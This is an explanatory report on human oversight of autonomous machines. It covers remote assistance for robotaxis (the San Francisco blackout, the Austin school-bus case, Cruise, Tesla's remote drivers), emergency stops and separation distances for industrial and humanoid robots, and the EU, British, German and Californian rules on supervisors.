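On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But cars sometimes also sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that they could proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution left over from the company's early deployment.

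Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the next five hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and agents took longer to respond. Some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

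Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, and after over 96 per cent of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings probably went well. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars when it reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

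The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. According to SFCTA's account of a March 2026 city hearing, at least three of the cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews called to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

The emergency services then faced a second queue, for the hotline that Waymo provides to city dispatchers. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The surge that caused the first queue had also slowed the hotline, so the city could not easily get help with a stalled car when it most needed it.

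Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended the service sooner. The timeline supports his view, since Waymo took almost an hour to suspend rides after the surge began, and the signals had been failing since noon.

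Poor handling of the queue of requests may have added to the delays caused by the shortage of agents, as Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* soon after the blackout. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent first answers the car at the back of such a jam, that car still can't move, and the answer may be out of date by the time it can. Waymo later told the city that it had begun to prioritise urgent problems, which suggests that its earlier system could have been better.

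Smith, a legal scholar, asks whether a car that waits in a traffic lane for advice has high automation (Level 4), which requires a car to reach a safe state by itself. If the car pauses in a lane where a human driver would not, Smith says Level 3 is arguably the better description. On that view, the remote agent fills in for the person who would otherwise take over from the driver's seat, but she may be busy with another car.

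Waymo has since added an alarm that detects a sudden rise in cars' requests for help at dark traffic signals. It can also tell the whole fleet that an area has lost power. Waymo's director of product management said that cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

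This fix is sensible because the software could already handle most dark signals and the requests for confirmation had become the bottleneck. But it removes the human check, and it only covers power cuts. An earthquake that cracked roads across the city would raise questions that nobody had answered in advance. As a more general precaution, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available, call in more staff or move requests to another centre. Reducing the number of robotaxis limits new trips, but cars already on the road may still need help.

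At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published the worldwide numbers two weeks earlier. It also would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without that information, the city cannot estimate how large a disruption the company could handle.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop signs were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

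The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car passed a school bus after consulting a remote agent. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle then passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

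The car had correctly stopped before it got help, but the agent's answer led it to wrongly pass the bus. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No", or what the images showed. The agent may have looked too quickly, misunderstood the question or had a poor view. Latency was probably not the cause, because the car was standing still and the bus had not moved. The agent was in the United States, so the case does not support Markey's concern about staff abroad. Five human drivers with a direct view of the bus also passed it, so the mistake (or indifference) was not unusual.

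The case also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that their cars can reject bad advice. A car can reject a path that runs through a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But the Waymo car sent its question because it was unsure whether the signals were active, so it had no reliable way to check the answer. The safeguard is much stronger for questions about where there is room to drive than for questions about what a sign or signal means.

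This may not be the only such case. Koopman writes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a remote assistant supplied the colour of a traffic light in an earlier Waymo mishap. He argues that someone who does this is doing part of the driving, even if the car is formally in charge. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he rejects the companies' claim that such staff have no role in safety. In the Austin case they did have one in practice, because a one-word answer determined whether the car passed children boarding a bus.

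A safer design would make a wrong "No" less dangerous. The car could require a second agent to agree before it drives past anything that might be a school bus, or it could wait until the bus moves. Waiting might hold up traffic for a minute or so, which matters much less than the risk to a child. But a company that applied the same caution to every question would soon have long queues, as in San Francisco.

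Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses before this. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would, in some circumstances, drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop sign.

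Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025, two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

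The recall concerned a software defect, so remote agents may have had no part in most of these violations. According to St-Pierre, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although police and cameras do not catch every violation.

### A car that did not wait for an answer

In the worst known accident of this kind, a driverless car moved on its own when it should have stayed still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, the General Motors affiliate. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic would have been reasonable. California suspended Cruise's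 permits for driverless cars later that month.

No remote worker could have prevented the Cruise car's first impact with the woman, but the car stopped before it dragged her. If it had stayed there until someone had looked at the pictures, a delay of several seconds, or even a minute, would have done far less harm than moving. Once it set off, a remote worker would have had only a few seconds to notice that it was moving, realise that the woman was underneath and order it to stop.

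Koopman's slides list deciding whether a vehicle may move after a collision among the jobs of remote staff. The Cruise case shows why this decision needs to come before the car moves. But waiting is also risky, because a damaged car in a fast lane can cause a second crash. Waymo's letter says that an alert asking staff to confirm a collision should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, and that the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. Pulling over is safe only if the car can reliably tell that nobody is underneath it or in its way, and the letter does not explain how the car does this.

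### Tesla's remote drivers

A remote driver can solve problems that advice cannot, such as getting a car out when its software won't move it, but can also crash the car. By mid-June 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA three crashes in which a remote operator was driving.

| Date and place | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 miles (13 kilometres) an hour |
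| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 miles (14 kilometres) an hour |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 miles (3 kilometres) an hour |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the two cars in Austin each had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. The Houston crash damaged property but injured nobody. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, it was the first crash that Tesla formally recorded as having a remote driver. Details of the Austin crashes became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports.

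Electrek points out that every remote intervention in these reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out successful interventions. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate what share of interventions end in a crash, because the company does not disclose how often its staff take over. Three crashes would be a much better record for fifty thousand interventions than for fifty. Tesla's Houston fleet had only three active cars at around that time, so a very large number of interventions there is unlikely.

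All three crashes happened within Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour. The low speed kept the damage small, but the operators still lacked the information they needed to avoid the obstacles. Tesla has not published its actual delay, but if the total were 0.4 seconds, a car at 9 miles an hour would move 1.6 metres in that time, which could matter beside a barricade. At 2 miles an hour it would move only 36 centimetres, so latency is a poor explanation for the Houston crash. By Tesla's account the stump was hidden, and a remote driver cannot get out to check what is in the grass.

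Waymo has a more restricted tool for a similar purpose. A specially trained agent in the United States can move a stopped car from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 miles an hour and with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. The restrictions give the agent fewer chances to make a mistake, but the tool probably could not have got Tesla's car out of the dead-end road, so someone would have had to go there and drive it out.

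## What can an emergency stop do for people working beside robots?

A person standing beside a robot can see it directly, without a remote supervisor's delays and narrow camera views. She often also has an emergency stop, a button that halts the machine. The button helps if she notices the danger a second or two ahead, but rarely once a fast arm is swinging towards someone within its reach. Suppose a worker walks towards an arm that is moving towards her at one metre per second. A good sensor can stop the arm in time if it detects her 0.9 metres away, but an alert person with a button needs about 3.6 metres.

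### Design first, warnings last

A draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025). They start with the machine itself, for example by making an arm lighter or slower, or by making a gap too narrow for a hand. If that isn't enough, they add safeguards, such as a fence whose gate stops the robot when it opens, or a laser scanner that detects people. They use warnings, instructions and training only for the risks that remain, and may not substitute these for the earlier steps.

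The measures come in this order because an arm built to be light and slow stays that way, while safeguards can fail, workers can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions. A fence also works badly if people often need to get past it, because someone eventually leaves a panel off.

The draft lists emergency stops alongside safeguards, as "complementary" measures. In ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, ISO (2015) prohibits designers from using one as a substitute for safeguarding. ISO (1996) had already called the emergency stop a "backup measure". A single human action must trigger it in any operating mode, and it must override the machine's other functions. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets the control by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

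Even so, an emergency stop does not make it safe to enter a robot's cell. ISO 13850 notes that the function does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. Suppose a worker presses the button, walks into the cell to free a jammed box and is hidden behind a pallet. A colleague who thinks the cell is empty can reset the button and press start. Before going in, the worker needs to disconnect the robot's energy supply and make sure nobody can reconnect it while she is inside.

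### Seeing, reaching and pressing

A person pressing an emergency stop goes through the same steps as a driver taking over an automated car. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987), Helander, Karwan and Etherton divided the total time into perceiving the movement, deciding that it is dangerous and moving a hand to the button. They modelled the hand movement with Fitts' law, which says that the time grows with the logarithm of the distance to the button divided by the button's size. Doubling the distance adds a fixed amount of time, and doubling the button's size removes the same amount. A large, nearby button saves part of a second of hand movement, but it doesn't help anyone notice the danger.

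It is hard for people working beside a robot to notice danger. Helander and colleagues wrote that a growing number of studies pointed to robots as the most hazardous equipment in industry. They blamed the programmable arm, whose motion people often find difficult to perceive. They were judging the robots of the 1980s, so their view is weak evidence about injury rates today, but people still can't tell from a paused arm what it will do next.

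Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men and found that the distance the arm travelled before the button stopped it increased linearly with the arm's speed. We would expect this if people take roughly the same time to react at any speed. The researchers thought the results were hard to interpret for safety, and nine volunteers are too few to show how slowly the slowest workers would react.

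The danger is greatest for people who have to work inside the fence. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* describes how a robot can crush a technician against a fixed object while she is programming it or looking for a fault, and proposes running the robot slowly during such work. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) recommended a maximum of 17 centimetres per second, below the 25 allowed by the American standard of the time. Beauchamp assumed that people would keep their faces at least 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot, because they could not see it clearly from any closer.

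Reaction times from the takeover research give a rough idea of why those few centimetres per second matter. Alert test drivers took 1.14 seconds on average to respond. In that time, an arm moves 28 centimetres at the American speed, far enough to hit someone 20 centimetres away, but only 19 centimetres at Beauchamp's. Both speeds are very slow for a working robot, and neither distance includes how far the arm travels while braking.

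Beauchamp's limit was for robots without a dead-man switch, a control that the technician must keep holding for the robot to move. The switch protects her much better than a button because she can stop the robot by letting go, without reaching for anything, and the robot would also stop if she fell or fainted. Otherwise, she still has to notice the danger. The switch also does little for a colleague she can't see.

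People may not make up for a faster robot by being more careful. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people shared a pick-and-place task with a robot arm in virtual reality. They reported more surprise and fear when the arm moved faster, but its speed had less effect on how they behaved. This may be partly because a virtual arm can't hurt anyone, but the result is still a reason not to count on frightened workers to stand further back.

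### How far away must a person be?

When a robot has no fence, sensors can slow or stop it as people approach, and the installer has to work out how early the sensors must react. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared space. ISO (2025) has since moved most of that specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot installations, which covers the separation distance in a mandatory annex.

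Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the 2016 specification:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

*S*h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. *S*r is the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake, and *S*s is the distance it covers while braking. *C* is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Z*d allows for error in measuring the person's position, and *Z*r for error in measuring the robot's.

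Suppose a worker walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the specification assumes when nothing measures her speed. The arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds. The table leaves out *C*, *Z*d and *Z*r, which would add to the sensor's distance. Its last column replaces the sensor with a person who presses a button after 1.14 seconds, the average reaction time of the test drivers.

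| Part of the distance | Sensor reacts in 0.1 seconds | Person reacts in 1.14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks until the arm has stopped (*S*h) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres | 1.6 × 1.44 = 2.30 metres |
| Arm moves before braking (*S*r) | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres | 1 × 1.14 = 1.14 metres |
| Arm moves while braking (*S*s) | 0.15 metres | 0.15 metres |
| Total | 0.89 metres | 3.59 metres |

The worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so every extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the distance needed. Someone who took 2.72 seconds to react, the average in the driving experiments, would need 7.7 metres. If the worker were 0.89 metres away when the danger began, the arm would reach her in about a third of a second, before most people could do more than flinch.

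These reaction times come from drivers. A technician with a thumb already on the button might be faster, and a colleague who has to cross the room would be much slower. The formula also assumes that the worker keeps walking. If the worker notices the arm and stands still immediately, only the arm's movement matters, and the danger is much easier to manage.

Slowing the robot reduces the required distance only a little, because most of that distance comes from the worker's walking. At half the speed and with the same braking time, a stop triggered by the sensor needs 0.77 metres instead of 0.89, and one triggered by a person pressing the button still needs 2.95 metres.

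Slow sensors also require a large gap between person and robot. Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate a distance of 2.92 metres for an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second, which implies half a second for sensing and another half for stopping. Braking accounts for only 7 centimetres of that distance, based on the maker's figures for a small KUKA arm. A faster sensor would therefore reduce the gap far more than better brakes would.

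### Where the calculation can go wrong

Some people move faster than the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. ISO (2010) states that its standard on positioning safeguards does not cover people who run, jump or fall. If the worker in the example ran at 4 metres per second, the sensor would need to detect her 1.85 metres away, twice the distance for walking. Jensen and Stobbe (2016), in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*, measured how quickly nine students could reach towards the danger area of a press after letting go of its buttons, and a substantial share of their hand movements exceeded 1.6 metres per second. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, use a speed of 2 metres per second for anyone within half a metre of the robot.

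The robot's stopping distance varies too. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* gives separate figures for different speeds, loads and arm positions. An installer who tests the stop with an empty gripper may measure a shorter distance than the same arm needs when carrying a heavy part.

Factories also have a reason to minimise the distance, since the robot loses time whenever somebody comes near. With an ordinary sensor, the robot slows down even for a delivery cart. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using a thermal camera to tell people from machines, and leaving out *S*h when the camera detects no body heat. In the example above, that would cut the distance from 0.89 metres to 0.25.

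They point out that mistaking a warm cart for a person would only waste time, while failing to recognise a person could injure someone. The wider-angle of their two cameras could not distinguish an empty room from one with a person more than two metres away. An ordinary scanner avoids missing people in this way because it treats every object as a person.

Bricher and Müller go further and use neural networks to locate individual parts of the body, so that the robot can move faster when only a less sensitive part is close. This shortened the robot's working cycle by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment, but they present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. Their measurements also show how delays add up. If a person appears just after the camera has taken a picture, the system cannot detect her until the camera takes another and the network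 processes it, and the robot then needs time to slow down.

A protective sensor that has to recognise people can fail silently in the same way as the robot it is supposed to monitor. Relying on one without a simpler sensor as a backup would be hard to justify for a 15 per cent gain in speed.

### When stopping causes harm

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must halt dangerous movements without creating new hazards. Designers must also make sure that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing it. This is sensible because hesitation delays the stop when time is short.

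With some care, engineers can meet this requirement for many machines. A magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place, and cutting its power could send the piece flying. ISO therefore notes that equipment such as chucks and brakes may have to keep running during an emergency stop. A gripper with an engine part hanging from it may also have to keep running. *E-Stop*, a page by the sensor maker Leuze, distinguishes stopping a movement from switching off the energy supply, and an emergency stop does not always require both.

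In some situations, any stop can cause harm. A robot arm that halts while pressing someone against a wall leaves them trapped, so an emergency stop must not interfere with functions that release people. If a surgical robot froze with an instrument inside a patient, the patient's breathing could still move tissue against it. The surgeon would need a way to withdraw the instrument, which a button that only stopped the motors would not provide.

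Cutting the power to a two-legged robot makes it fall, because it stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. New Chinese standards require humanoid robots to update their measurements of their own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). An engineer who helped draft the standards told the newspaper that a humanoid with a lower rate could hardly move.

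A falling robot can do serious damage. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a stiff, uniform pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. This speed is √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the robot's height. A robot whose joints went limp would crumple and land closer to its feet, though it might drop whatever it was carrying. A worker standing one metre away would be outside the 0.89 metres in the earlier example, but the falling robot could still hit them.

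Automatic stops have the same drawback. If a scanner cuts a humanoid's power whenever someone comes too close, the robot could fall on that person.

The robot might do better to stand still or lower itself to the floor under power, but both require working motors, sensors and balance software. If the balance software has failed, a bystander can either cut the power and make the robot fall immediately, or leave it on and risk a fall somewhere else. She then has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button, which ISO 13850 is meant to make unnecessary.

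### A standard for robots that can fall

None of the older standards deals properly with this. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites. Companies were already using self-balancing robots when BSI described this gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and also found that standards lagged behind the technology. Engineers have been studying the problem, though, and most of the studies were about physical safety, including how to control a robot when its hardware fails or it falls.

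ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in the words of ISO's summary, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a robot component maker that takes part in the working group. The standard should therefore appear around the middle of 2028. In June 2026, national standards bodies were still reviewing a committee draft. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

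The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a warehouse humanoid that a remote worker steers at every step, but would presumably cover one that walks by itself and only sometimes gets help. A second part, on how to install and use these robots safely, is still to come.

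China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They include a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, which Beijing Daily reckons is about half an adult's strolling pace. The newspaper calls this limit a safety "red line", although it is only a recommendation. The standards mostly cover performance, such as picking up rigid objects successfully at least 90 per cent of the time. That may be a reasonable minimum for a young industry, but it still allows a robot to fail one attempt in ten.

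Mandatory safety rules are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for nine compulsory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). Until such rules exist, buyers have to rely largely on the manufacturer's own assessment. Few people have yet lived or worked beside a humanoid for long, so a clean record so far should not reassure buyers much. In its draft of the basic machine standard, ISO warns designers not to infer a low risk from a small number of accidents.

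### Robots with a remote supervisor

Some supervisors, called teleoperators, control robots from a distance. Bower (2026), in *Robots don’t run themselves*, lists them among the new jobs that companies need to fill as they put robots into more workplaces. The draft revision of ISO 12100 has a new section on remote control, which it defines as control from a place "without visibility to the hazard zones". The teleoperator therefore has to rely on cameras.

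The remote worker is also slower than someone in the room, because latency can raise a response time of 1.14 seconds to about 1.44. If a humanoid that can come to a safe halt in 0.3 seconds crosses a living room at 0.5 metres per second, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, she must start reacting when the two are still about 3.6 metres apart. Many living rooms are not much bigger than that, and she may have even less time if a child runs towards the robot or comes round a door.

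As with robotaxis, a remote worker can still help with problems that can wait, such as guiding a robot out from behind a sofa. The robot itself has to protect people from a sudden movement, and in a small room it can't rely on keeping its distance from them.

The remaining approach, which ISO ranks first, is to build a machine that does little harm when it touches someone. The 2016 specification allows contact between people and robots if the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. It distinguishes between a blow that a person can recoil from and contact that clamps them against something, such as a wall or a worktop. A designer can meet such limits with a light, slow arm and weak motors. But weak motors don't reduce a robot's weight, so a humanoid whose hands do little harm on contact can still hurt someone if it falls on them.

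Employers influence when the remote worker uses her stop button. Bower warns that robot staff can do worse work when they are judged on speed alone, and reports that companies are giving more weight to whether staff follow procedures and act safely when unsure. He runs a firm that supplies such workers, so he has an interest in presenting the job as skilled. His advice is still sound, because production targets make supervisors reluctant to stop a machine.

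A person in the room with a robot should have her own emergency stop button and know what it does. A manufacturer could tell her in one sentence whether the robot will stand still, kneel or fall when she presses it, and how far away she should be.

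## What does the law require, and who is blamed when intervention was impossible?

Most laws on autonomous machines require a supervisor to have some information and some way to stop the machine, but few require that she have enough time to intervene. Britain's law goes furthest, because it will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution until she has had a chance to take over. But it does not protect people whose job is to watch the road constantly, who are the most likely to be blamed after a crash. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

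### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI in safety-critical products. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, override it, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

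The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when people follow the instructions.

Together, the two articles require information and authority, but neither says how quickly a supervisor must be able to act. A court could still decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee a robot that will hit someone in a third of a second, but it would have to reach that conclusion itself.

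A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, criticised Article 14 for not seriously addressing the finding that people supervise a machine less well as it becomes more accurate. The adopted text mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much, but only requires that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness gives weak protection. In the Volvo experiments, trainers told 60 drivers that the car would not detect objects on the road, and 16 of the drivers still hit one.

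Standards bodies have to turn this general wording into requirements engineers can test. Manheim and Homewood worry about this because the Act assumes that oversight works without offering evidence or defining what oversight requires. They cite an earlier warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

### How the Act reaches robots and cars

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them, partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as managing road traffic, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A type of system already on the market by the date that applies to it need not comply unless its maker significantly alters the design,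 but public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The same law changed how the rules apply to machines. Articles 14 and 26 would have applied directly to robots, but lawmakers moved machinery to a part of the Act where they do not, and told the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that the aim was to reorganise the duties without abolishing them, but that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

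The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over to machinery include Article 14 but not Article 26. Robot makers will therefore have to design for oversight, but these rules need not require a warehouse to give its supervisors authority or support. This is because the Machinery Regulation governs products, not workplaces. Employers will still have general duties to keep workers safe, but the part of the AI Act that deals with supervisors who fear their managers will no longer apply to machinery.

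Machinery has now joined cars and aircraft in the same category. When the Commission writes technical rules for cars and aircraft, it must take the AI Act's design requirements into account, including Article 14. Neither article gives direct rights to a driver using partial automation. Medical devices remain under the AI Act itself, so from August 2028 both articles will apply directly to a surgical robot if it counts as high-risk.

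### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers supervisors in more detail than the AI Act does. It defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising "autonomous mobile machinery" (EUR-Lex, 2026), which would include the delivery robots in the warehouse example. Its rules are written for a supervisor who watches remotely and only some of the time.

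Where a machine needs such a supervisor, the maker must give her "a complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning. The machine must alert her to present or impending dangers that require her to intervene. Remotely, she may only start it, stop it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run unless this supervisory link is active.

The regulation allows a supervisor to give commands only while she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen. This is a sensible condition for starting a robot. Read literally, though, it would also forbid her to stop one when a camera fails, which is when she would most want to. The rule that the machine can't run without an active supervisory link should deal with most such failures, provided the designer treats a failed camera as a broken link.

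The regulation does not mention how much time the operator needs, and it sets no limit on how many robots the operator may watch. These rules are less necessary because the regulation does not rely on the operator for protection. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out the operator's orders. The machine must also work inside a guarded zone, detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk requires it.

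In the warehouse, the robot did not recognise the man, and the woman upstairs had one second to save him. The duty to alert her would not have helped, but this regulation also requires the robot to detect people. Its failure to detect him would raise a question about whether its maker had complied, and her slowness would not excuse the maker.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A carmaker therefore can't get a vehicle authorised as self-driving if the vehicle relies on a person to catch its mistakes.

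Some authorised cars will still hand over to a person when they reach their limits. The Act calls her the user-in-charge: she sits where she could control the car, but isn't controlling it. Before she has to take over, the car must issue a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request. The government must set requirements, as far as is reasonably practicable, to make sure that:

- anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
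- she has long enough to prepare to take control and then take it;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car deals safely with the situation if she never responds.

While the car drives itself, the Act gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way it is driven. She loses this immunity when the transition period ends, or if she has deliberately tampered with the equipment to use the feature where it isn't authorised. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that she has chosen to leave.

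Suppose the transition period is ten seconds. If the car hits a cyclist after eight seconds, before the person in the driving seat has touched the controls, she is immune. If she is still asleep after twelve seconds and the car drives into a lorry instead of stopping safely as it should, she is immune from offences that result from that failure. If she takes over after six seconds and hits the cyclist two seconds later because of something the car had done, her liability depends on whether her own driving fell below that of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances".

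Those last words could strongly affect whether a court excuses a driver's clumsy swerve. The court might excuse it if it knew how often distracted drivers take control before checking a mirror, but might not if it had in mind an ordinary driver who had been watching the road all along.

The immunity is also weaker in practice because a person who relies on it must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. To prove this, she would probably need the car's records, which the manufacturer would likely hold.

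Parliament left the length of the handover period to be decided later. In *Automated Vehicles*, a consultation on safety principles, the government says it will deal with the safety of handovers elsewhere in its rules. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that an earlier call for evidence raised the idea of a minimum interval. Most of the scheme was not in force when Parliament passed the Act, and in 2025 the government said it was aiming to implement it in the second half of 2027.

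If nobody in the car is in charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or developer, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard. Both can be companies. The duty belongs to an organisation that can hire more people when the workload grows, even though a remote worker may do the monitoring.

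The immunity applies to criminal offences. For injuries, a 2018 British law generally requires the insurer to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### Germany and California

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The vehicle must be able to drive without continuous monitoring. If it can only continue by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge the proposal.

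The German law comes close to covering time, information and authority together. When the vehicle signals that it needs a decision, it must leave a "sufficient" reserve of time, though the law does not give a number. It must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger someone, and it must stop safely on its own if the radio link fails. The supervisor therefore decides without time pressure, because the vehicle is already stationary. This design would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, where the Waymo car had also stopped before it sent its request for help.

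California's rules on remote operators have been looser. The state's 2018 regulations for testing driverless cars required a communication link that gave the remote operator the car's location and status and let her talk to passengers. She needed a suitable driving licence and training. The definition allowed but did not require her to be able to drive the car or bring it to a safe stop.

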